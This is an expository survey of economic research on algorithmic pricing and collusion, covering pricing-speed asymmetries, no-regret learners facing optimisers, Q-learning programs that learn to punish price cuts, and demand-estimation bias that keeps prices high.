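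Impatience helps sustain high prices here, although it normally makes them harder to sustain. Salcedo's result that monopoly profits are inevitable applies when sellers care very little about what happens after the next revision of an algorithm. Lamba and Zhuk object that this is unrealistic. At an interest rate of 5% a year, even an effective discount factor of 0.5 would mean a seller revises its algorithm only once in 20 years. With five revisions a year, the factor is about 0.99, and a wide range of outcomes is possible again.

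To narrow the range, Lamba and Zhuk consider only Markov perfect equilibria, in which a seller's new rule depends only on the rival's current rule. In all of these, both sellers earn at least the competitive profit, and at least one eventually earns roughly the monopoly profit or more. They argue that other equilibria require implausibly complicated plans. In their example, keeping prices competitive might require the sellers to answer a deviation with thirteen "always low" rules in a row, then one "always high", and then more irregular switching. This argument is reasonable, but the result depends heavily on the restriction. Ederer (2022) notes in *Discussion of “Pricing with Algorithms”* that the result also assumes two firms and a finite set of prices.

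In an early version of their paper, *AI, Algorithmic Pricing and Collusion*, Calvano and colleagues also objected that Salcedo's claim depends on each algorithm being able to "decode" the others from time to time while the others stay unchanged. Lamba and Zhuk reply that decoding is easy in their model, because a seller can try each price and see how the rival responds. With ten prices, that takes ten trials. It would take far more trials if the rival's program also responded to earlier prices.

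### Unequal pricing speed

Prices can also rise when one seller simply reacts faster than the other. Brown and MacKay (2023) studied this in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, using data on online retailers and a model of firms that change prices at different frequencies.

Suppose one seller in the duopoly changes its price once a week and the other can react within minutes. The slow seller knows that the fast one will charge its best response to whatever price it sets for the week, which makes the slow seller a Stackelberg leader. As before, both sellers gain, but the fast one charges less and earns more. The fast seller makes no threat, since it only chooses the most profitable response to the current price.

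Brown and MacKay also find that if firms can choose how often to change prices, they choose different frequencies. The usual assumption that all sellers set prices at the same time would then be wrong even if every seller could buy the same software.

The data are hourly prices of allergy drugs at the five largest online retailers of these drugs in the United States, from April 2018 to October 2019. Two retailers could change a price within an hour. A third changed prices once a day, early in the morning, and the last two once a week, just after midnight on Sunday. When one of the weekly retailers changed the price of a product, the two fastest retailers made 13% and 34% more changes to their own prices for that product over the next 72 hours. They had not done so in the two days before, which suggests that they were reacting to the weekly retailer and not to a common change in costs.

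The slow retailers also charged more for identical products. The daily retailer's prices were about 10% higher than the fastest retailer's, and the weekly retailers' prices were about 30% higher. The model predicts the direction of this gap but may not explain its full size. In the duopoly, the slow seller charges only 3.4% more than the fast one, and retailers differ in other ways that affect prices, such as how much their customers compare offers. After fitting their model to the data, Brown and MacKay estimate that unequal pricing technology raised average prices by 5% and profits by 10%, compared with a market in which all five retailers set prices simultaneously.

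### Programs that follow a rival's price

When both sellers use programs that react to each other's prices, the effect can be larger. Suppose each program in the duopoly charges 0.893 plus half of the rival's price. Both then settle at 1.786, which gives them 67% of the extra profit available from monopoly pricing. Neither seller wants to change its program, because if it cut its price by 0.10, the other program would cut its own by 0.05, and the cut would attract fewer customers than if the rival's price had stayed the same. Programs that follow each other's prices more closely can sustain higher prices, reaching 2.016 if each follows 90% of a rival's price change and the monopoly price of 2.083 if each follows the whole change.

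Brown and MacKay exclude strategies that reward cooperation and punish defection, but still find that simple linear rules like these can support the monopoly price. They also prove that if any firm's program depends on a rival's price, competitive prices cannot be an equilibrium. However, a program that copies every price cut discourages rivals from cutting prices, so the difference between a reaction and a threat is small here.

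Prices set by linear rules do not always converge, either. Brown and MacKay mention two Amazon sellers of a book about flies. One charged 0.9983 times the other's price, while the other charged 1.270589 times the first's. Each full round of updates raised both prices by about 27%, until the book cost nearly $24 million.

In *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, Brown and MacKay give one firm both greater speed and a lasting commitment, while its rival cares only about its current profit. The fast firm's program charges a high price as long as the rival charges a target price, and otherwise quickly undercuts the rival. If the program in the duopoly can react instantly, a rival that ignores the target can earn at most 2.446, the leader's profit. The fast firm can therefore demand any price that leaves the rival with that much. It does best by making the rival charge about 2.19 while charging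 about 2.02 itself. It then earns 2.74, more than the 2.604 it would earn if both charged the monopoly price.

This is a threat, but only one firm makes it, and it can work without the rival understanding it. Brown and MacKay show that a linear version works against a rival that just adjusts its price in whichever direction has been raising its profit. The fast program lowers its price whenever the rival does, so the rival's customers seem less sensitive to price than they are.

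### A learner and a rival that never reacts

All these programs respond to a rival's price according to a rule their owners chose. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) shows that allowing only programs that cannot make threats may not be enough to keep prices low.

In the main model, two sellers offer identical products that cost them nothing to produce, and whoever charges less makes all the sales. Total demand is 1 at any price up to 1, so the monopoly price is 1. Sellers choose prices from a grid with *k* steps, such as 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1 for *k* = 100. In the stage game, no Nash equilibrium includes a price above 2/*k*, so competitive prices are close to zero on a fine grid.

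The first seller, the learner, installs a no-regret algorithm. The second, the optimiser, then looks for a profitable way to price against it. If the optimiser always charged 1, the learner would soon charge slightly less and take every sale. Always charging a low price would earn the optimiser little. It can do much better by drawing its price at random in every round from a distribution that stays fixed whatever the learner does.

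Suppose the optimiser's price exceeds *p* with probability 1/(*ep*) for every *p* between 1/*e* and 1, where *e* is about 2.718. The price is then never below 0.368, exceeds 0.50 with probability 0.736 and 0.75 with probability 0.490, and is exactly 1 with probability 0.368. If the learner charges *p* in this range, it sells with probability 1/(*ep*) and earns

*p* × 1/(*ep*) = 1/*e* ≈ 0.368.

Every price between 0.368 and 1 therefore earns the learner practically the same. If the learner settled near 0.368, the optimiser would sell almost nothing. To prevent this, the optimiser makes the highest prices slightly more likely, so that a price just below 1 is the learner's best choice. A no-regret learner then charges this price in almost every round.

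The learner now sells only when the optimiser charges about 1. This happens in 36.8% of rounds, so the learner earns about 0.37 per round over all rounds. In the other 63.2%, the optimiser undercuts the learner at an average price of about 0.58, so it also earns about 0.37 per round overall. Buyers pay 2/*e*, or about 0.74, on average.

The optimiser could choose another constant *c* in place of 1/*e*. The learner would then earn *c* and the optimiser *c* × ln(1/*c*), which is highest when *c* = 1/*e*. But the choice does not have to be exact for prices to be high:

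| Optimiser's fixed strategy | Learner's price | Optimiser earns | Learner earns | Average price paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always charge 1 | Just below 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Any price from 0 to 1, equally likely | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Tilted distribution, *c* = 1/2 | Just below 1 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Tilted distribution, *c* = 1/*e* | Just below 1 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.74 |

These figures are limits for a very fine grid and many rounds. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues computed the optimiser's best distribution numerically and found that each seller earns about (*k* − 1)/(*ek*), or 0.364 when *k* is 100. The learner then has the same expected profit at every price from 0.36 to 0.98, and it chooses 0.98 if the optimiser puts slightly more probability on a price of 0.99. They checked grids of up to 200 steps but did not prove the formula for all *k*.

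They proved that high prices benefit both sellers when one is a no-regret learner and the other is an optimiser that earns at least as much as it would by choosing all prices with equal probability. The optimiser can use any method, including one that reacts to the learner. First, against an optimiser that prices uniformly at random, the learner could earn at least 0.2 by charging 0.5, so it has no reason to charge less than 0.2. The optimiser therefore makes the sale whenever it draws a price below 0.2, which guarantees it some profit. Second, if the optimiser earns *c* on average, it must charge at least *c*/2 in at least a share *c*/2 of the rounds. The learner could have earned *c*²/8 by always charging *c*/2, and since it has no regret, it earns about that much or more.

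### An equilibrium in the choice of algorithms

Neither seller in this scenario has a reason to change algorithms. According to Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025), Collina and Arunachaleswaran at first thought the scenario had little to do with real markets, because they expected the learner's owner to notice that the rival was profiting at its expense and switch algorithms.

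Suppose the learner's algorithm has no swap regret, and the optimiser uses the fixed distribution that maximises its own profit. The optimiser cannot earn significantly more than its Stackelberg value against such a learner, and this distribution already earns it that much. The learner faces a rival whose distribution never changes, so it cannot do better than to find the best price and keep charging it, which its algorithm does. The two programs therefore form an approximate Nash equilibrium among all possible algorithms, with an error per round that vanishes as the game gets longer. It makes no difference whether the sellers choose their algorithms in turn or simultaneously. (Against a mean-based learner, the optimiser might still gain by varying its prices over time.)

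Prices fall if both sellers use mean-based no-regret algorithms. Each seller learns to avoid the highest price, then the next highest, and so on until both charge competitive prices. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove this for identical products, but their bound on the time it takes is proportional to *k*^(3*k*), where *k* is the number of prices in the grid. With 20 prices, *k*^(3*k*) is about 10^78. Actual learning may be much faster, but the theorem does not show this. The result also does not extend to all no-regret algorithms, because some pairs of them can sustain high prices.

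### How much the model proves

The proven guarantees are tiny. Uniform random pricing guarantees the optimiser only 6/625, just under 1% of monopoly revenue, and the learner's guarantee is then about a thousandth of 1%. With fewer than about 200 prices, 6/625 is no higher than 2/*k*, the highest price that could count as competitive. The evidence for prices of about 0.74 therefore comes from the numerical results and the calculation above, not from the general theorem.

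The model has only two sellers. Each sees the other's whole price distribution in every round, while a real seller sees at most the prices actually charged. Fixed total demand also matters, because the sellers' combined sales don't fall when prices rise.

The finding that an equilibrium without threats can bring prices close to monopoly may depend most on the assumption that products are identical. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues extend their results to a market in which the seller with the higher price keeps some customers, but only if buyers are sensitive enough to price differences. In the duopoly used here, where the products differ more, the Nash equilibrium in algorithms still exists, but the optimiser's best commitment is the Stackelberg leader's price. That price and the learner's reply are only about 4% and 1% above the competitive price. The optimiser gains nothing by randomising,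 because the learner responds only to the optimiser's average price, and the optimiser earns more when its price does not vary.

### Does collusion require threats?

Harrington (2018), who proposed a way to make collusion by pricing software unlawful, defines collusion as the use of a reward-punishment scheme to keep prices high. Calvano and colleagues define it the same way. On this view, sellers who charge high prices without such a scheme have failed to optimise, which is less worrying because they could earn more by cutting their prices.

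Arunachaleswaran and colleagues reply that, in their equilibrium, both sellers choose the best algorithm they can, given the other's, and neither algorithm explicitly encodes a threat. The optimiser's prices cannot punish the learner because they do not respond to anything the learner does. The learner has no swap regret, a property that other researchers have proposed as a sign of competitive behaviour. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues therefore suggest that economists may need a broader definition of algorithmic collusion.

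Hartline disagrees. "Collusion is a two-way thing," he told Quanta Magazine, arguing that a single player must be able to avoid it by its own actions. He would allow only algorithms without swap regret, a rule that would exclude the optimiser's algorithm. Mallesh Pai, an economist at Rice University, said in the same article that a regulator can hardly object to prices that merely seem wrong without a threat or agreement to point to.

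The dispute is largely about whether the learner's adjustment counts as a threat. The learner charges almost 1 in nearly every round, so the optimiser could earn almost 1 against those prices by always charging slightly less. Its regret is therefore about 0.63 per round. The optimiser doesn't undercut because the learner would gradually lower its price too, and both would earn less. The learner would respond this way to any change in the market, and nobody designed it to punish rivals, but the optimiser has much the same reason to keep its prices high as a seller facing a grim trigger.

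This equilibrium would also mislead an investigator who forced one seller to cut its price for a single round and watched the other. If the optimiser charged 0.97 for one round, it would earn 0.97, and the learner would hardly react, since one round barely changes its records. The investigator would conclude that the optimiser had been making a mistake, and would need to force a much longer price cut to see why it wasn't.

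### When some sellers stop using the software

In a larger market, some sellers may still set prices by hand. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) examines how this affects high prices. The model has *N* sellers of identical products and a monopoly price of 1. At first, all sellers use AI agents whose strategies, which can include threats, form an equilibrium of the repeated game. Then one seller "defects" to manual pricing, modeled as a no-regret strategy, while the other sellers' agents keep their strategies.

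Sellers can deter undercutting with a punishment milder than a price war that drives the price to zero. If all sellers charge 1 until someone undercuts, and then charge 1/*N*, no seller gains by undercutting, because each already earns 1/*N* per round and could earn at most about that much during the punishment. A no-regret defector would trigger the punishment and then keep charging just below 1/*N*, so the price would stay near that level.

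Collina and colleagues also find how high the price can remain. Suppose the defector is the seller with the lowest profit, which is at most 1/*N* in the original equilibrium. It cannot earn significantly more after defecting, or the original strategies would not have been an equilibrium. Since it has no regret, no fixed price would have earned it much more either, so the lowest price among the other sellers can exceed *p* in at most a share 1/(*Np*) of rounds. This is the same type of distribution that the optimiser used against the learner, with 1/*N* in place of 1/*e*. It limits the average market price to about

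(1 + ln *N*)/*N*,

which is 0.85 for two sellers, 0.52 for five, 0.33 for ten and 0.06 for a hundred. If the defector's profit is not the lowest but is no higher than the median, the limit is the same up to a constant factor. Collina and colleagues construct an equilibrium that reaches it. When a seller defects there, only one designated rival responds by drawing prices from this distribution, because if all the others did so, the lowest of their prices would usually be much lower.

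The effect of a seller switching to manual pricing depends on which seller switches. In one equilibrium, a favoured seller charges just below 1 and makes all the sales, while the others charge 1 because they would punish each other for undercutting. If the favoured seller switches, it keeps its price about the same, and the market price stays close to 1. Collina and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators may achieve more by checking low-profit sellers than by focusing on the most profitable ones.

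If *M* sellers defect, the price is at most about *M*/*e*^(*M*−1), whoever they are and whatever the others do. This bound is 0.74 for two defectors, 0.41 for three, 0.09 for five and 0.001 for ten. In a large market, the bound for two defectors is weaker than the bound for a single typical defector, because an equilibrium only restricts what happens when one seller departs from it. With a hundred sellers, it takes six defectors to guarantee a price below 0.06.

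These limits assume that the AI agents do not adapt to the defection. If they can form a new equilibrium after learning which seller defected and what strategy it uses, the price can stay close to 1 however many sellers there are. The agents no longer have to deter defection by keeping the defector's profit low, so they can keep charging 1 and let the defector undercut them slightly.

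## Algorithms that learn to punish price cuts

In most of the markets described so far, high prices depended on a strategy that someone chose, such as a rule for following a rival's price. Programs may also learn a reward-punishment scheme by trial and error, without anyone intending it. Most experiments on this question use Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989 for problems with a single decision-maker.

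### The update rule

A Q-learning program keeps a table with a row for each state and a column for each action. In a pricing game with two sellers, the state is usually the pair of prices from the last period, and the actions are the prices the program can charge next. The number in each cell estimates the long-run discounted profit from charging that price in that state and choosing the best price in every later period. After each period, the program updates the one cell it has just used:

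new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + δ × highest value in the next state's row).

Here δ is the discount factor, and α, the learning rate, determines how much the latest experience counts. The last term lets the algorithm learn about punishment. If a price cut earns more today but leads to a state in which the rival charges less, the low value of that state gradually reduces the value of the cut. Exponential weights keeps only one total per price, so it cannot record such consequences.

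Suppose two sellers can charge only 1.473 or 1.925. Each seller's profit per period is:

| Own price | Rival charges 1.473 | Rival charges 1.925 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.473 | 0.2229 | 0.3679 |
| 1.925 | 0.1180 | 0.3375 |

Let δ be 0.95 and α be 0.15. At the start, each cell holds what its price would earn for ever against a rival that prices at random, which is 5.908 for the low price and 4.555 for the high one. Now suppose both sellers charged 1.925 in the last period and, by chance, do so again. The program earns 0.3375, and the highest value in the next state's row is 5.908, so the new value of the high price is

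0.85 × 4.555 + 0.15 × (0.3375 + 0.95 × 5.908) = 4.764.

This is still well below 5.908. If the value of the low price stayed the same, it would take 22 such updates before the high price looked better.

The program also has to explore. In the experiments below, it picks a random price with probability e^(−β*t*) in period *t*, so it chooses entirely at random at first and gradually relies more on its table. A single Q-learner in a stable environment eventually finds the best policy under fairly general conditions. When the rival is also learning, the environment keeps changing and no such guarantee exists, so researchers rely on simulations.

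### The 2020 experiment

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let two Q-learning programs compete for customers who choose between two products or buy neither. Each unit costs 1, and a seller charging *p* against a rival's price *r* sells

quantity = e^((2 − *p*)/0.25) / (1 + e^((2 − *p*)/0.25) + e^((2 − *r*)/0.25)).

Each seller serves 47% of customers at the competitive price of 1.473 and 36% at the monopoly price of 1.925. The programs could choose from 15 evenly spaced prices between 1.43 and 1.97, which makes 225 states and 3,375 cells.

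In each of 1,000 sessions, two programs with identical settings played until neither program's preferred price had changed in any state for 100,000 periods. This took 850,000 periods on average with intermediate settings, and several million when the programs explored a lot. Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of α and β, and the average profit gain was between 70% and 90%. At the settings they studied most closely, it was 85%, about what the sellers would earn if both charged 1.77.

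They also removed the conditions that make punishment possible. Programs with no memory of past prices earned little more than the competitive profit. So did programs that gave little weight to future profit. At a discount factor of 0.35, the profit gain was 16%, and up to 12% could come from rounding the competitive price up to the nearest available one. Prices were therefore high mainly when programs could punish price cuts and gave future profit enough weight for punishment to deter them.

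Prices stayed high under many changes to the market. The profit gain was 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. It was about 70% with 100 available prices and above 77% when the products were perfect substitutes. Collusion was weakest when an additional seller entered and left at random. The profit gain then fell below 60%, and a sizable share of price cuts became profitable.

### Forcing a price cut

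To find out why the programs did not undercut each other, Calvano and colleagues stopped the learning and forced one program to charge, for one period, the price that would earn it the most in the short run. Both programs then followed their learned strategies.

Suppose both sellers charge 1.78. Under the demand formula, a seller that cuts its price to about 1.60 earns 0.355 in that period instead of 0.323, a gain of 10%. But in the next period, the rival lowers its own price by about 13%, to 1.54. Prices then climb back, usually within five to seven periods. With this punishment included, the cut reduced the seller's discounted profits by 3–4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

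The programs learned punishments short enough for cooperation to survive a rival's random price cuts. They never learned a grim trigger, which punishes forever. A program using one would have done badly during training, because the rival's random exploration would soon have set off a permanent price war.

After a small price cut, both programs went on to charge even less than the reduced price. This makes sense as a punishment, but would not be expected if the programs were simply drifting back to their usual prices.

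### Sellers who move in turn

Competing programs are unlikely to change their prices at exactly the same moment. Klein (2021), in *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, therefore studied Q-learning programs that take turns. In this setting, a program only has to track the rival's current price, so with 15 prices its table would need 225 cells instead of 3,375.

When the programs could choose from only a few prices, they often settled on high prices and sustained them by punishing price cuts. With more prices available, they increasingly ended up in cycles where prices fell gradually until one seller jumped back to a high price. Klein found that these cycles were generally not equilibria, though they kept average prices above the competitive level.

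Calvano and colleagues point out that taking turns also has a drawback as a model of online markets. Each seller must keep its price fixed while the other moves, whereas real software can react very quickly, and this commitment may itself make coordination easier.

### What the programs learn with two prices

With 15 prices, the strategies are too complicated to list. To see what Q-learning programs learn, *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) reduces the market to the two prices in the earlier table. A strategy then specifies a price for each of four states, so there are 16 strategies and 256 pairs of strategies, few enough to check them all.

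With a discount factor of 0.95 and no further exploration, two pairs of strategies that punish price cuts are equilibria. In one, both sellers use a version of the grim trigger. In the other, both use "win-stay, lose-shift", which charges the high price if both sellers charged the same price last period and the low price otherwise. Under this second strategy, if one seller cuts its price, both charge the low price for the next period and then return to the high one. The seller that made the cut earns 0.030 more in the period of the cut and 0.115 less in the next. Always charging the low price is also an equilibrium, but it involves no punishment.

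Of 1,000 simulations, 41% ended in win-stay, lose-shift; 2.4% in grim triggers; and 3.6% in always charging the low price. The remaining 53% ended in pairs of strategies that were not equilibria. Yet both sellers charged the high price in about 75% of periods. The two punishing equilibria can account for at most 43 percentage points of this, so over two-fifths of the joint high pricing came from pairs in which at least one program had failed to learn a best response.

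### A learned equilibrium or a high price nobody has undercut

Den Boer and colleagues also show that a forced price cut can be misleading. In their example, each seller charges the low price if seller 1 undercut seller 2 in the last period, and the high price otherwise.

If an investigator forces seller 1 to cut its price, both sellers charge the low price in the next period and then return to the high one. This looks just like a punishment and makes the cut unprofitable. But seller 1 never reacts when seller 2 undercuts it, so seller 2 could charge the low price forever and earn 0.3679 per period instead of 0.3375. The high price survives only because seller 2's program has not learned that undercutting is more profitable.

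Forcing seller 2 to cut its price as well would have exposed the problem. Testing both sellers is not always enough, because a longer price cut can be profitable when a one-period cut is not. A more complete test freezes one program, calculates the best reply to it, and compares that reply with the other program's strategy. In a learned equilibrium, each program's strategy is a best reply to the other's. If the high price is a mistake, the program's table gives undercutting too low a value, perhaps because the program rarely tried it or tried it when the rival was behaving differently.

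Calvano and colleagues ran this more complete test. In about half of the sessions at their main settings, both programs played best replies to each other at the prices they reached. Across all sessions, a program could have earned only 0.2% more on average by switching to its best reply.

Den Boer and colleagues object that being close to a best reply does not prove collusion, since two sellers who always charge the competitive price are also playing best replies. That is true, but in the sessions with exact best replies the average profit gain was 85%. If prices are that high and neither seller can gain by changing strategy, the rival's reaction must make price cuts unprofitable. At a price of 1.78, a seller whose rival never reacted could earn 10% more in every period, so with an average loss of 0.2%, such missed opportunities cannot be common. The evidence for learned punishment with 15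 prices is therefore better than the two-price simulations suggest, though the programs very rarely play best replies in every state they might encounter.

### The cost of slow learning

The objections about time and design are harder to answer. Early in training, a rival prices almost at random whatever a seller does, so the seller can't learn that price cuts are punished. In the two-price simulations, win-stay, lose-shift becomes an equilibrium only after about 12,300 periods. To learn it, programs that have settled on the low price must then happen to try the high price at the same time, often more than once. The chance of this happening in a given period is about 2% at first but falls below 0.01% by period 40,000. Reducing exploration ten times faster shortens the wait, but only 16% of simulations then end in a punishing equilibrium, compared with 46% of the corresponding simulations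 at the original speed.

Den Boer and colleagues calculate that a seller with a discount factor of 0.95 gets 99.9% of its total discounted profit in the first 165 periods, when the programs are still pricing almost entirely at random. The profit gain after hundreds of thousands of periods is therefore worth practically nothing to such a seller.

Random pricing yields a profit gain of about 50% in this market, but only because the 15 available prices average 1.70, well above the competitive price. If the prices are centred on the competitive price, random pricing yields a profit gain of about −50%. Real sellers are much more patient than the simulated ones, but Q-learning works poorly when the discount factor is very close to 1, and the share of punishing equilibria in the two-price simulations falls to zero.

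Sellers may also have little reason to choose Q-learning. Den Boer and colleagues compared it with Exp3, the no-regret algorithm described earlier, at a discount factor of 0.9999. Each figure is the profit gain of the seller using the algorithm on the left, based on discounted profits from the start of the game.

| Seller's algorithm | Rival uses Q-learning | Rival uses Exp3 |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.49 | 0.26 |
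| Exp3 | 0.62 | 0.37 |

Exp3 earns more against either rival, so a seller choosing between these two would pick it. But the comparison covers only about the first 84,500 periods, and at the end of them the Q-learning programs still choose a random price 71% of the time. It shows that a seller using Q-learning gives up profit while the program learns, but not that a fully trained program is easy to exploit.

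The programs also start at the same moment, with the same settings and the same list of prices. Their initial values are calculated from the profit function, which a real seller would not know. The revised version of *Artificial Collusion*, published in *Management Science* in 2026, accepts that Q-learning can learn collusive equilibria, but only on timescales irrelevant to a firm's objective. It argues that firms would seem to need an explicit cartel agreement to synchronise their programs this closely.

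Firms could train their pricing programs before using them. Calvano and colleagues tested this by giving trained programs new partners. The profit gain fell from 85% to about 20% because each pair had learned its own way of coordinating. The gain then recovered, and this second round of learning took less than a tenth as long as the first. Den Boer and colleagues object that sellers do not know the demand for their products and can learn it only from real customers. A program trained on the wrong demand might need much longer to adapt.

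### A faster learner

Q-learning is slow partly because it treats each price as unrelated to the others, so what it learns about charging 1.70 doesn't help it evaluate a price of 1.74. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, used the same market to test a more modern algorithm, soft actor-critic, which can choose any price in a range.

This algorithm replaces the table with two neural networks, a critic and an actor. The critic estimates the value of each price given the last prices, and the actor uses these estimates to choose a price, with some randomness. Each update also changes the estimates for similar prices, and the algorithm stores its experiences to learn from them repeatedly. It can also explore more where the best price is less clear. It maximises average profit per period, so nobody has to choose a discount factor for very short periods.

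In 100 runs of 50,000 periods each, prices first fell towards the competitive level and then rose. The average profit gain at the end was about 30%, and gains ranged from 10% to 60%. The average is less than two sellers would earn by choosing prices at random from the same price range, so the evidence for collusion depends on how the programs react to price cuts.

Frick forced each seller in turn to cut its price for one period. The cut was unprofitable in 36% of these tests (95% confidence interval 30% to 43%). This is a share of tests, one for each seller in each run, although Frick's abstract calls it a share of simulations. A run in which neither seller can gain from such a cut contributes two unprofitable tests, so at most 36% of runs are of this kind.

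A price cut can be unprofitable even if rivals don't punish it. After 10,000 periods, 41% of the tested cuts were unprofitable, but prices were still close to competitive, so there was little to gain from undercutting. The share fell to 29% after 30,000 periods and later rose to 36%, though the confidence intervals for these two figures overlap.

The prices that followed the unprofitable cuts are better evidence. The rival lowered its price for about one period, and then both sellers raised their prices gradually, each step depending on the other seller matching it. In one run that Frick examined in detail, the programs forgave small price cuts but settled near the competitive price after large ones. When Frick repeated the unprofitable cuts for five periods, 83% of them remained unprofitable.

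Frick also reports that when cuts were profitable, the gains were typically only hundredths of a percent. But these figures average the gain over 100 periods. If both sellers charge about 1.56, which corresponds to a profit gain of 30%, a seller can raise its profit by about 1% for one period by undercutting. Averaged over 100 periods, that is a gain of only 0.01%, even if the rival does not react. A tiny gain therefore does not show that the programs had nearly learned to punish.

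Frick's main reply to den Boer and colleagues concerns speed. The simulations take it as given that both sellers have chosen learning algorithms, and ask how quickly those algorithms can learn to collude. How long that is in practice depends on how often prices change:

| Algorithm | Periods | Every ten minutes | Every hour | Every day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, intermediate settings | 850,000 | 16 years | 97 years | 2,300 years |
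| Soft actor-critic | 50,000 | 11 months | 5.7 years | 137 years |

A period also has to be long enough for customers to respond to the new price, which rules out very short periods for many products. Soft actor-critic learns fast enough that a business might care, but only if prices change at least every hour or so and demand stays the same for years. Adding sellers makes it harder for the algorithms to learn to punish price cuts. With three sellers, the average profit gain was about 25%, and with four sellers it took about 100,000 periods before punishments made a substantial share of price cuts unprofitable.

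Frick briefly mentions an even faster algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, which reached a profit gain of more than 80% in about 5,000 periods, or seven months if prices are set hourly. It did so by charging high prices whatever its rival did, so the rival could have undercut it without being punished.

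## High prices caused by faulty learning

Programs much simpler than proximal policy optimisation can also keep prices high without punishing price cuts. Each seller could earn more by cutting its price, but its own sales records make it seem that a cut would not raise its earnings.

### Leaving the rival out of the data

Suppose each seller in the duopoly estimates demand from only its own prices and sales. It fits a straight line to this data and charges the price that would earn the most if the line were correct. The true demand is still 2.5 − own price + 0.4 × rival's price.

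If both sellers charge the same price in every round, sometimes 1.50 and sometimes 1.70, each sells 1.60 units at the lower price and 1.48 at the higher one. Each concludes that demand is 2.5 − 0.6 × its own price, which makes the monopoly price, 2.083, appear best. If the rival's price had instead varied independently around 1.60, a seller would have sold an average of 1.64 units at 1.50 and 1.44 at 1.70. It would have estimated the correct slope, −1, and charged 1.57. If both sellers keep making independent trials and updating their estimates, their prices approach 1.5625, the competitive price.

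Statisticians call the error in the first case omitted-variable bias. Whenever the seller raised its price, the rival did too, and some of the rival's customers replaced those the seller lost. Demand therefore looked less sensitive to price than it was.

The bias can also be partial. If a seller's rival typically changed its price by ρ whenever the seller changed its own by 1, the estimated slope is −1 + 0.4ρ. When ρ is the same for both sellers, they will find their current price optimal if it is 2.5/(1.6 − 0.4ρ).

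| Rival's typical change, ρ | Estimated slope | Resting price | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −1.2 | 1.389 | −0.78 |
| 0 | −1.0 | 1.563 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.8 | 1.786 | 0.67 |
| 1 | −0.6 | 2.083 | 1 |

Programs that follow half of each other's price changes also settle at 1.786. With those programs, the rival really would respond to a price cut. Here the response appears only in the seller's records, and if the seller cut its price on its own, the rival would not react.

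*Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing* (Light and Wang, 2026) shows that, under certain conditions on demand, learning sellers converge to this kind of resting point when their experiments are correlated and they cannot see some rivals' prices. They converge to the Nash equilibrium if they see all prices or if the unseen rivals' experiments are independent.

### How price trials become correlated

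Researchers in revenue management, which studies how to price things like airline seats, often use demand models that leave out competitors. *Learning and Pricing with Models That Do Not Explicitly Incorporate Competition* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2015) examines what happens when competing sellers use such models. It responds to a conjecture that these models may incorporate the effects of competition anyway.

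*Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026) reports that the 2015 paper showed that long-run prices could be below, at or above the competitive level, depending on the first few prices. The 2015 paper constructed short price histories after which prices never change. In the duopoly, for example, suppose seller 1 charges 1.886, 1.686 and 1.786 in the first three rounds, while seller 2 charges 1.886, 1.786 and 1.686. If demand has no random noise, both estimate a slope of −0.8 and charge 1.786 in the fourth round. Their sales then match their predictions exactly, so neither has a reason to try another price and both charge 1.786 forever, even though either could earn about 1% more by charging 1.607.

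This shows that a mistaken price can last, but not that sellers are likely to arrive at one. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, found that a common learning algorithm can produce the necessary correlation on its own. The upper confidence bound algorithm, or UCB, gives each price a score, which in the basic version is

average profit at that price + √(2 ln *t*/*n*),

where *t* is the current round and *n* is the number of times the seller has charged that price. The algorithm always picks the price with the highest score. The second term favours prices it has rarely tried. A monopolist using UCB would eventually find the best price, but UCB makes no allowance for a rival, and it chooses at random only to break ties.

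Suppose two sellers use the UCB algorithm to choose between a high and a low price, and demand has no noise. Each tries both prices once in the first two rounds. Whether or not they try them in the same order, they end up with identical records, so they charge the same price in every later round. Each therefore compares the profit when both charge the high price with the profit when both charge the low one, and the high price looks better. Hansen and colleagues prove that the share of rounds with low prices goes to zero, even though a seller would earn more by charging the low price, whatever its rival did.

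They also simulated sellers choosing among 91 prices, with a competitive price of 0.40 and a monopoly price of 0.80. They compared a refined version of UCB with an ε-greedy algorithm, which usually charges the price with the best average profit but picks a random price 1% of the time. These are the median prices after two million rounds:

| Random noise in profit | UCB | ε-greedy |
|---|---|---|
| up to ±10 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
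| up to ±1 | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| up to ±0.1 | 0.75 | 0.41 |

Noise makes the two sellers' records differ, so they no longer experiment at the same time. With the most noise, the two UCB sellers' prices were within a cent of each other in only 3% of simulations, compared with 69% with the least. Even noise of ±0.1 is large relative to the competitive profit of 0.144 per round, so high prices do not require almost perfectly predictable demand.

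Hansen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 2014 and 2015 price data for 830 products on Amazon. The prices of a product's top two sellers tended to be either almost uncorrelated or almost perfectly correlated. For the products with the steadiest demand, judged by day-to-day variation in the number of new reviews, the two sellers' prices were more correlated and higher relative to other sellers' prices. This fits the theory, but shared cost changes could also make prices move together, and Hansen and colleagues could not see the sellers' costs or algorithms. They do not claim that UCB-like learning caused the pattern.

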